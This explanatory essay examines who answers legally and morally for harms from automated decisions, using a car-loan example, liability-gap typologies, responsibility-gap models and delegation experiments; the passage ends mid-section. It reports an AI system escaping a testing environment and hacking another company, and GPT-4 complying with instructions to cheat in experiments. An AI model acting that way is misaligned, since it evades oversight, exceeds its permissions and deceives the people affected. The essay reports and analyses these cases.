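# Automated decisions that no one answers for: effects on contracts, property and legal remedies

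## What a legal claim assumes about who must answer

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets credit, who keeps a job or a benefit, and whose property a lender seizes. Many of these systems are optimisers. Someone sets an objective, such as maximising the money recovered or minimising costs, and the system searches for the actions that best achieve it. When such a decision does damage, the organisation that ran the system may explain it as the output of the optimisation, and then no person or organisation accepts the decision as its own.

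Contracts, property rights and legal remedies all depend on an answerable party, meaning a person or organisation that others can identify, call on to justify a decision, and compel to provide a remedy. That party has to be a legal person, which is a human being or an organisation that the law allows to hold rights and duties, to sue and to be sued. Software is not a legal person. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI's current legal status as property, without rights or duties and so without direct liability. People harmed by an AI system therefore have to find a legal person to answer for it.

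### Rights, and the people who owe the duties

The standard analysis of legal claims comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Hohfeld on Rights*, Hohfeld (1919) calls duty the "invariable correlative" of a right. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it, and the two statements describe the same relation. Hohfeld thought "claim" was the best synonym for a right in this strict sense, and he distinguished it from a liberty, which he called a privilege. He illustrates a privilege with a shrimp salad whose owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and an owner who holds on to the dish so that he can't eat it does not wrong him. A person to whom no one owes a protective duty is in roughly the same position as X, since she may keep what she has only for as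 long as she manages to.

Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, takes the point further with the example of a child whose father died at war during the pregnancy and whose mother died in childbirth. Sreenivasan argues that this child has no right to parental care at all unless some definite person bears the duty to provide it. Even the reply that relatives or the state owe the care depends on naming another duty-bearer. Most of the trouble with automated decisions is less drastic, because the right exists but its holder cannot get anyone to honour it.

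An invented example illustrates the difference. A loan servicer, which collects payments for lenders, runs an optimiser over its car loans. One night the system marks 200,000 loans as in default and sells the cars to good-faith buyers, who pay without knowing of any problem with the sale. Each borrower loses $1,500, or $300 million in total, and the servicer has $60 million in assets. The same error may underlie all 200,000 default flags. The servicer bought the model from a vendor, and a committee at the servicer set the objective. The vendor is usually called the developer, which builds a system, and the servicer the deployer, which uses it on other people.

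A borrower in this position would start with her loan contract. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) lists among the facts that create a contractual obligation between A and B that each is a human being, that neither is under age, that A has made an offer and that B has accepted it. A company can take the human being's place because it is also a legal person. Hohfeld also warned against confusing the agreement, which consists of mental and physical facts, with the obligation that the law attaches to those facts. Software can supply many of the facts, for example by sending the offer and logging the acceptance, but it cannot owe performance. Under a long-standing common law rule, an agent who stays within actual or apparent authority binds the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. This rule requires a principal. A human agent also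 owes the principal loyalty and care, but an AI agent "can owe nothing", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the duty has to fall on someone else, such as the deployer.

A contract right typically binds only the person who made the promise, whereas a car owner's property right binds everyone. For Hohfeld, property in the strict sense is a set of legal relations about a thing, and he divided the owner's right into separate claims, one against each other person in the world. The property theorist James Penner objects that this requires too much information, and Sreenivasan amends the analysis to answer him. On either view, the owner does not need to know in advance who all the duty-bearers are. Once the car is gone, however, she has to identify who took it, because one person can breach the duty to leave it alone without anyone else breaching theirs. That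 duty does not bind a program, even though it binds every person in the world.

A legal remedy needs someone to pay, someone to explain and someone to change the system. According to the policy institute Chatham House, a remedy in human rights law comprises effective reparation, accountability for those responsible and measures to prevent a repeat, and complainants must know how to complain and to whom. In February 2020 the Hague district court ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which social security claimants were likely to commit fraud. Such an order is useful only if it reaches someone with the power to switch the program off.

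### Blame, answerability and liability

"Responsible" covers several ideas that lawyers and philosophers keep apart. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which requires that a moral agent caused the harm by acting faultily. Answerability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an oversight committee. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's version, the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Liability is a narrower idea, in which the law makes a party bear the legal consequences of the harm, usually by paying for it.

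Blame, liability and the duty to answer often fall on different people. An institution may require an answer from someone who did nothing wrong, because that person can afford to pay, can explain what happened, or is at the top of the hierarchy. A person can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under vicarious liability, one party, typically an employer, pays for wrongs done by another who acts for it.

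An organisation can answer where no individual does. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft engine that fails. The airline can hold the aircraft manufacturer liable without finding out which subcontractor supplied the engine, and the manufacturer can then pursue the supplier. If an employee of the manufacturer drew up a dangerous design, the company may be liable, and it can decide whether to take the matter up with the employee. A company has no body, but its registration, designated agents and headquarters allow others to identify it, communicate with it and subject it to consequences. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this addressability.

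So the borrower does not have to work out which committee member argued for the objective. Perhaps nobody on the committee deserves blame, which may be ethically troubling but leaves her claim against the servicer largely unaffected.

### Denied decisions, shared decisions and ownerless systems

A claimant's prospects depend heavily on why no one answers for the decision. The simplest situation is a denied decision, where an answerable party exists but disowns the decision. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (Canada, 2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

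A much larger dispute began in November 2026, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's system had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face on its own (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has not disowned the incident. It published technical and independent reports and said it had strengthened its safeguards, but complained that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The organisation behind the system is known, and the dispute is about how far it must answer for what the system did.

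With a shared decision, many parties contributed and none of them did enough to meet the conditions of liability alone. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes distributed software whose parts several different people may design, own and operate, "none of whom determine their behaviour directly". The car-loan example can go this way too. The vendor may say that its model worked as described, the committee that its objective was lawful, and the servicer's staff that they merely ran what they had bought. (People also tend to feel less responsible as more of them share a decision, which is a separate problem from the legal one.)

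An ownerless system has no legal person behind it, or none that anyone can find. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They expect such situations to become common, though their leading example is hypothetical. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agents set up from the start to act on their own behalf and agents that outlive or become separated from their human principal. The legal problem has a precedent in maritime law, which lets courts arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when its owner does not appear.

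Custers and colleagues sort the failures by where liability ends up, in a typology of four "liability gaps":

- The law holds no one liable, typically because technology has taken over the decision.
- The law holds the wrong actor liable, often the nearest human operator, who had little control.
- More than one actor is liable, and all of them escape by passing the blame around.
- Several legal regimes compete, and each actor shelters under the one that suits it.

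When a system has no owner, the most direct result is that no one is liable. Shared decisions can lead to any of the four outcomes, depending on who argues best and where the parties are based. If a party successfully denies responsibility, the victim may bear the loss, or it may fall on a junior operator.

On their account, a harm for which nobody is liable is not necessarily a gap. When lightning strikes a person and nobody had a duty of care, no one pays, and most people would agree that no one should. They contrast this with an autonomous drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes, and wounds someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer's product worked as intended. They do see a gap here if the law assigns no liability, because people chose to fly the drone and may have created a danger by doing so. Their test is whether liability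 matches moral responsibility, so two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it contains a gap if they hold different views of who ought to bear the loss. A borrower who really had stopped paying, and whose car the servicer was entitled to sell, would be a poor example of a gap.

### The five links of a claim

A claim can help the borrower only if five conditions all hold.

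| Link | What the claimant needs | In the car-loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A legal person to sue | Servicer, vendor or lender? |
| Attribution | A rule that treats the act as that person's act | Was the system's sale the servicer's sale? |
| Breach | A broken duty, unless liability is strict | Was the loan in default, and did anyone check? |
| Causation | A connection between the breach and the loss | Would she have lost the car anyway? |
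| Remedy | Money she can collect, or an order someone can obey | Who can pay her, or return the car? |

A borrower can easily identify a servicer whose name is on her statements, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect identification to become hard. In their opening story, set in 2030, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults other companies' models along the way. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the software agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying each AI action to a human principal "thin identification". It doesn't determine who should pay, but a court can't decide that without it. Existing procedure allows for some uncertainty about who the defendants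 are. According to IBTimes UK (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties that the state may name later.

In law, attribution means treating an act of an employee, a company organ or a machine as the act of a legal person. *Operational Agency* locates the difficulty in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which is designed for either a tool with little autonomy that a legal person controls or a highly autonomous actor that is already a legal person. An optimiser that picks 200,000 cars to sell fits neither description well. Its owner can exploit this by arguing that it did not control or foresee the particular decision, a defence that worries Leibo and colleagues. Courts have not been especially receptive to such arguments so far. Besides the Air Canada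 ruling, Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. They still see a "legal attribution gap", because technical protocols can show that an AI agent was authorised to act without showing who is legally responsible for it. They are also promoting their own registration architecture to fill that gap, which is a reason to treat their claim with some caution.

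To establish breach, the borrower must usually show that someone owed her a duty and broke it. Unpredictability is a weaker defence than it seems, because in a line of common-law cases cited by Blycha and colleagues, the kind of harm had to be foreseeable but not the exact way it came about. A servicer could know that wrongful sales were likely without being able to predict which cars the system would pick. In the OpenAI dispute, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. OpenAI wrote in August that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", while the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to test its models. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) quotes both statements, and they could both be true. The absence of a human instruction is a good answer to a charge of intent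 but a weak one to a charge of carelessness, which doesn't require that anyone directed the action. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

Developers and deployers tend to dispute causation, with the developer blaming misuse and the deployer blaming a flaw in the product. Investigators can usually settle such a dispute about an aircraft engine. With complex software, it may be unclear what anyone could reasonably expect of the product or what would count as misuse, and Custers and colleagues see liability falling on the wrong party or on nobody as a result. Causation is also harder for the borrower to prove if she was behind on her payments, because a careful human reviewer might have taken the car too.

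The claim must also produce a remedy. California is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation. These remedies work only if the defendant has assets and controls its own systems. A claim against the car-loan servicer is less promising. A borrower could prove every other part of the claim and then have to share 60 million dollars with everyone else who lost a car that night. Ordering the servicer to return the cars would not help much either, since it has already sold them.

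## How responsibility weakens when several people and a machine share a decision

Diffusion of responsibility can mean either that people feel less responsible for a decision they share or that outsiders find it harder to hold any one of them responsible. The feeling influences how much care people take before anything goes wrong. The difficulty of holding someone responsible matters afterwards, when the borrower wants to know who will answer for the sale of her car. Adding a machine to the group can change both, and the experiments seem to give conflicting results about how.

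### From bystanders to learning machines

In a classic 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% tried to help, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear and 31% of those who believed four could. The participants weren't deciding anything together, so the experiment shows only that people are less likely to act when they think someone else might.

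In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed. She added three obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

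Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for machines that learn in 2004. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that they may be able to do neither if the machine keeps learning while in use. It would then be unfair to blame them, and we can't blame the machine either.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) distinguishes two current uses of the term "responsibility gap". In the first, the agent that would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as a young child, an animal or (often) an AI system does. The second kind of gap is procedural and can arise without a machine. Everyone involved is a competent adult, but the way they reach the decision leaves no single person responsible for it.

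### Who could have prevented the outcome?

Naumov and Tao study the procedural kind. They represent a decision as a tree, with a node for each step and a yes or no at the end of every branch. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some step leading to it, the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever everyone else did.

They work backwards from the ends of the branches to find out who had that power. W(a, no) is the set of nodes from which agent a can force a "no". It contains the endpoint of every branch that ends in "no". It also contains any earlier node where a has an action after which every possible next node is already in the set. When the decision is "yes", agent a is responsible if the path passed through W(a, no).

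*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) takes the American Minuteman II nuclear missile as its first example. The President authorises a launch, and two officers sitting 12 feet apart must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch alone. Formally, responsibility is diffused when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao warn that this can produce a "circle of blame", though each officer remains fully responsible despite the other's involvement. If the missiles are not launched, the same procedure produces a responsibility gap, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch.

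When a committee of three decides by majority in a simultaneous ballot, no member could have changed a 3–0 result by voting the other way. After a 2–1 vote, either member of the majority could have changed the result, but only because of how the others happened to vote. Naumov and Tao hold a person responsible only if that person could have guaranteed a different outcome however the others voted, so on their definition no committee member is ever individually responsible, even after a 2–1 vote. They also consider a dean who can either make an unpopular decision herself or pass it to such a committee. The dean remains responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the matter either way at the start.

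The test gives the following results for the car-loan servicer, if its managers act simultaneously.

| Procedure | Responsible if the cars are sold | Responsible if they are not sold |
|---|---|---|
| Two managers must both sign before a sale | Both managers | No one |
| The system sells unless two managers both object | No one | Both managers |
| Three committee members vote by majority | No one | No one |
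| An executive decides or passes the choice to the committee | The executive | The executive |

It therefore matters a great deal whether a sale goes ahead or stops by default. Under either of the first two procedures, a servicer could truthfully say that two people oversee every sale, but only one procedure leaves anyone individually responsible for a wrongful sale. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real procedure of the type that leaves no one individually responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed that he would live.

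A responsibility gap sometimes closes when people act in turn and know the earlier choices. Jiang and Naumov imagine three dancers, Ann, Bob and Charles, whose team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If they dress independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If the men choose first, only Ann can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible. Acting in turn doesn't close the gap in the clemency case. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by itself.

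Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if every possible path includes a step at which a single agent can dictate the outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. Avoiding diffusion in a procedure where people act one after another also requires an elected dictatorship. Organisations often adopt committees and joint sign-offs to stop one person from deciding alone, so they may have good reasons to accept some diffusion or a gap.

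A machine complicates the analysis in two ways. The first is that agents in these models can be artificial, so an optimiser may count as responsible even though it can't answer to anyone. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that its responsibility should, for now, probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. The second is what the people know. Naumov and Tao describe a man who draws the wrong straw. He could have picked the other one, but he didn't know which was which. They think it unreasonable to hold him responsible, so they also require that an agent knew how to prevent the outcome. A manager who sees 200,000 default flags, without reasons, may be in the same position with respect to any particular car. If she had a button to stop the whole batch, though, she did know how to prevent the outcome.

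The test is weak for the 3–0 vote in particular because it relies on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in a 1969 paper. He imagined someone who does wrong of his own accord, unaware that another person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. This person couldn't have avoided the act, yet it seems right to blame him. A committee member who votes enthusiastically for an unlawful sale is in much the same position. People may therefore have done wrong even where there is a gap in the formal sense, which means only that nobody could have stopped the decision alone.

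Claimants face a version of this problem when proving causation, where courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened anyway. Courts have long made exceptions when each of two causes was enough on its own to produce the harm. The borrower can also avoid the question by suing the servicer itself.

### Why each member of a group takes too little care

Splitting a loss weakens each person's reason to prevent it, even when everyone is clearly responsible. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each team member chooses how much effort to make and alone bears the burden of that effort, while payments between members can depend only on the joint result.

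Holmström wrote about dividing a team's output, but the argument applies equally to losses. Suppose member i bears a fraction sᵢ of any loss. For the group, one more dollar of care is worthwhile if it prevents more than a dollar of loss. Member i pays the whole dollar but saves only sᵢ times the loss prevented, so she stops too early unless sᵢ equals 1. The fractions must sum to 1, so they can't all equal 1. If ten members share the loss equally, each gives it a tenth of its true weight.

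Care can fall by much more than a person's share of the loss suggests. Suppose each member of a ten-person team can check loan accounts, and spending x dollars on checks reduces the expected loss by 200√x dollars. One more dollar then prevents 100/√x dollars of loss, which falls to a dollar when x reaches 10,000, so the group is best off if each member spends $10,000. A member who bears a tenth of the loss saves only 10/√x dollars with her next dollar, so she stops at $100. She keeps $9,900 but adds $18,000 to the expected loss, nine-tenths of which falls on other people.

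One solution is to charge every member the full loss. A team of ten would then pay ten times the damage, so someone outside the team has to take the surplus. Another is to find out who skipped the checks and have a court make that person pay, which largely solves the problem. Holmström's result therefore matters most when nobody can reconstruct how the group reached its decision.

A machine can't pay its share of the loss. If people attribute half the harm to the software and the borrowers never recover that half, the ten members split only the other half, and each takes only a twentieth of the total loss into account.

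### What people do when someone else can do it for them

The team members in Holmström's model care only about money. Real people also dislike seeing themselves as unfair or dishonest, which may restrain them when financial incentives don't. Several experiments suggest that delegation weakens this restraint.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. When participants decided for themselves, a substantial fraction shared fairly. When participants could hire agents, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing, even though the agents had no direct reason to favour the people who hired them. A participant could get a selfish split without asking for it by continuing to hire an agent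 who made one.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people who lose out from a decision place less blame on someone who delegated it. In groups of four, one player could split the money equally, choose a split that favoured himself and a second player at the expense of the other two, or leave the choice to the second player. The two potential losers could then punish either or both of the others. Delegating shifted responsibility, as measured by punishment, away from the first player, and they conclude that this can be a strong motive for delegating.

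This might be reasonable if the second player had a real choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, removed the fair option once the first player delegated, leaving the intermediary to choose between two unfair splits. First players who delegated were still punished less and kept more money than those who made a selfish choice directly. The intermediaries were punished more, unless all they did was start a random draw between the two splits. On the prevention test, this shift of blame is backwards, because only the first player could have brought about a fair result. Call-centre staff are familiar with being blamed in this way. The shift also helps to explain the appeal of what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, an arrangement that keeps complaints away from anyone who could change the decision.

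Having someone else announce a decision does not always shift blame the way delegating the decision can. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the original player decided the split and a spokesperson announced it. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair split that the spokesperson had announced. Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to the way the spokespersons delivered the news.

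### Delegating to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments involving machines. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 US cents for each roll, depending on the number reported. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, while honest reporting earned 35 cents on average. In Study 1, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing between honest and dishonest examples for the machine to learn from, or turning a dial from maximising accuracy to maximising profit. Study 2, with 801 participants, let people in the delegation groups report for themselves if they preferred.

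| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

These differences are very large. People given a dial may be tempted to move it a notch or two away from complete accuracy, which could inflate the number of cheats, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead. They explain the pattern by plausible deniability, since someone who sets a goal can profit without spelling out the lie. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules had to spell it out and were still less honest than those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected that result. They had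 also expected more people to delegate when the method left them more deniability, but about half delegated whichever method was offered.

The machine may matter less than the vagueness of the instruction. In Study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, mentions "some evidence" of worse intentions towards machines once a tax-reporting task is included. Any such effect is small compared with the fall from 95% to 15%.

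The agents differed much more. When participants asked for outright cheating in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the institute's summary. In the tax task the figures were 26% and 61%. Many human agents refused even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. An organisation that replaces such people with software loses a check on bad instructions that it may never have known it had. Of the safeguards the researchers tried, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions worked best. But they tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

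A committee that tells an optimiser to maximise the money recovered is acting much like a participant who turned the dial to profit. The comparison is limited because participants were playing for cents and had no customers, regulator or lawyers to worry about. The experiments show that people ask for more when they can ask vaguely. But each participant gave instructions alone, so the experiments don't test whether ten people deciding together would behave worse than one.

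### Whom other people hold responsible

If delegating to a machine makes people less scrupulous, it matters whether others still punish them. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, an experiment whose hypotheses and methods were preregistered, or recorded in advance. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and leave 40 for a charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to be selfish or generous. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged each combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

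Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.35 when a human had recommended the selfish choice, and 4.33 when the AI had. Leib and colleagues had predicted that human advice would be the better excuse, because observers could shift more of the responsibility onto a human adviser, but they detected no difference between the two sources. The study had a good chance of detecting a one-point difference, so whether the adviser was human or AI is unlikely to have had a large effect.

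This result counts against the idea that a machine is an especially good excuse, though it can still be one, since selfish advice from either a human or an AI reduced punishment by about a fifth. Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a 100-point scale. After selfish advice, they gave the human adviser 37.8 points and the AI 35.7, a small difference in an exploratory analysis. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too small to affect punishment, or that evaluators didn't want to pay more to act on it. Evaluators also couldn't punish the adviser, which may have made them less attentive to where the advice came from.

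Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report a larger difference. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than they could repay. The other team member was either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two was at fault. Participants assigned more responsibility to the human (themselves, in some versions) when the teammate was an AI. In Study 1 the human's score rose from 40.8 to 47.8 on a 100-point scale. Across the four studies the increases ranged from 7 to about 14 points. (The largest is either 13 or 14, because the paper gives two different values for one average.)

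Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In Study 2, perceived autonomy accounted for somewhat under half of the effect. They found no sign that threats to self-worth or beliefs about the AI's mental abilities explained it. They did not preregister the four studies, leaving more room for chance findings and flexible analysis, but the effect pointed the same way in all four, which is fairly reassuring.

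Despite the size of the effect, participants in the last three studies still assigned the AI between about 35 and 44 points of responsibility out of 100, on a scale that ran from the human to the AI. That share does not help a rejected loan applicant unless a legal person takes it over.

### Can all of these results be true?

These findings are probably compatible, because the researchers observed different people at different moments. Participants in the die-roll experiments chose in private, before anyone had complained, and faced no punishment. The evaluators and the readers of the bank stories judged behaviour after the fact. A manager may ask a machine for something she wouldn't do herself and then find that onlookers blame her just as much. She may even wrongly expect to escape blame, though none of these experiments measured what people expected.

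Leib and colleagues also found, as did Nyilasy and colleagues, that an AI reduced the human's responsibility less than another human did. The effect is larger in the bank studies, perhaps because a teammate shares the work while an adviser leaves the choice to someone else. If observers think a machine has little freedom, it may deflect less responsibility than a human subordinate would. Oexl's result does not fit this explanation well, because people there punished an intermediary who had no power to be fair.

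It also matters which human is blamed. The bank stories involved one employee and one AI, but in a real servicer the people who set the objective may work several floors away from the person who uses the system. If people blame the employee nearest the machine, the result may be one of the gaps that Custers and colleagues describe, where the wrong actor is liable. Assigning more responsibility to "the human" therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. An experiment to settle this would need at least a goal-setter, an operator and a machine, with real money at stake. Nyilasy and colleagues also recommend studying larger teams.

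Short fictional scenarios can't show how people behave when a job or a lawsuit depends on their answer. Someone who accepts 59 points of responsibility in an online survey loses nothing by it, and might answer an internal investigator differently. Every bank study used loan processing, so the effect may not carry over to hospitals or police work.

The scale is another limitation. Participants who divide 100 points between two parties can't say that both were fully responsible or that neither was, and they can't assign any responsibility to the bank or the software vendor. Yet when a sale needs two signatures, the correct answer on the prevention test is that both parties were fully responsible. Judges and juries also face different choices from the participants. Once the AI is ruled out as a defendant, fault that people first assigned to it may shift to the victim or the user, an effect known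 as blame leakage.

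## How an organisation reaches a decision that nobody in it owns

The wrongful sales at the car-loan servicer would have taken months of ordinary office work. People there chose an objective, bought a model, picked a cut-off score, connected the model to the auction system, approved the batch and answered the phones the next morning. Almost all of them could have prevented some of the damage, and each has a fairly good reason to think the decision was somebody else's.

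### From the objective to the complaint

The committee that set the objective had the most power over the outcome. It had the optimiser maximise the money recovered, but could also have had it subtract the losses that wrongful sales caused borrowers. Its members can truthfully say that they never chose anybody's car. People can choose a bad objective without bad intentions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an American algorithm that helped to decide which patients got extra care, one of a family of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

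The manager who bought the servicer's model could have insisted on a trial with the servicer's own loans, or on the right to inspect how the model scored them. She can say that she relied on the vendor's expertise. According to Steep, in *Unlimited Liability*, no clear legal doctrine yet divides liability between the developer, the software vendor, the company that deploys the tool and the employee who uses it. Secrecy strengthens the buyer's excuse. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, point out that firms have commercial reasons to keep their models opaque, and a manager can't easily vouch for something that the vendor won't let her examine. (She could, of course, have declined to buy it.)

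A model of this kind typically produces a score, such as the probability that a borrower has defaulted, and an analyst has to pick the score above which the system sells the car. This cut-off determines whose losses count, though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose a sale gains the servicer $2,000 if the borrower has defaulted and costs it $500 in complaints and paperwork if she hasn't. At a probability p of default, the servicer expects to gain 2,000p − 500(1 − p) dollars by selling, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. If the analyst adds the borrower's own loss of $1,500 to the cost of a mistake, the cut-off rises to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.2, four out of five borrowers who score right at the line haven't defaulted, yet the servicer still breaks even on average by selling their cars. The analyst can say that she only carried out the committee's objective, and the committee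 may never have seen the cut-off she chose.

The engineer who connected the scores to the auction system could have capped the number of sales per night, or held each sale until a letter had reached the borrower. The specification included neither safeguard, and she followed it. After that, sales went ahead unless somebody intervened, much as fraud accusations did when Michigan's unemployment agency let software make them. A clerk who had to sell 200,000 cars by hand would probably have asked at some point whether the number was right.

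Next, a manager approves the batch. Spending one minute on each account would take her more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work, so in practice she approves a list without checking each account. Her excuse is that nobody could have checked them all, but this is weak if she could have stopped the whole batch. If she had no authority to stop it, she had what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, which means being responsible on paper but unable to intervene.

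A reviewer's signature may later help the organisation argue that a person made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used when patients' doctors had approved care. The suit alleges that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the lawsuit depends on whether people made the decisions, the court will need to know how much time the reviewers had and what happened to those who disagreed with the tool, because a signature is weak evidence that anyone examined the patient's case.

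By the time borrowers complain, their cars have already been sold. A call-centre worker can apologise, but she can't return a car or change the cut-off, and she is right to say the decision wasn't hers. Her supervisor might still prevent a second night of sales by telling the committee about the first morning's calls. But if the supervisor's job is to close complaints within a target time, she has no particular reason to pass them on.

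### Accountability sinks, and why organisations keep some of them

A call centre whose complaints reach nobody with the power to act is an accountability sink, a term Dan Davies introduced in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. In one of his examples, from 1999, the airline KLM put 440 live squirrels through a shredder at Schiphol airport because they had arrived without the right papers. The airline had instructions from the Dutch government, the government had rules about importing animals, and the staff at the shredder could change neither. Davies suggests that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, the call-centre worker isn't accountable for the sales at all, even though she is the only person a borrower can reach.

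Davies accepts that large organisations need some arrangements of this kind. The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing the book for Project Syndicate, says one of its main themes is delegation, which keeps an organisation's work manageable. With a thermostat, nobody has to keep checking a room's temperature. The head of a servicer with two million loans can't hear every caller's story. A clerk who could waive the rules for callers she liked would treat the others unfairly, so a rule that staff can't bend protects borrowers as well as managers.

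This makes it hard to object to sinks as such. A better objection to the servicer's arrangement is that information about errors had no other way to reach the committee. DeLong's summary pairs delegation with strong feedback, which means amplifying the most important outside signals and keeping enough capacity to act on them. A servicer could give its call-centre staff no power over sales and still, for example, have the system stop automatically when more than a hundred borrowers dispute a default in one day. Borrowers would then have some influence over the system, even though no individual caller could get a decision reversed on the phone.

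### The operator nearest the machine

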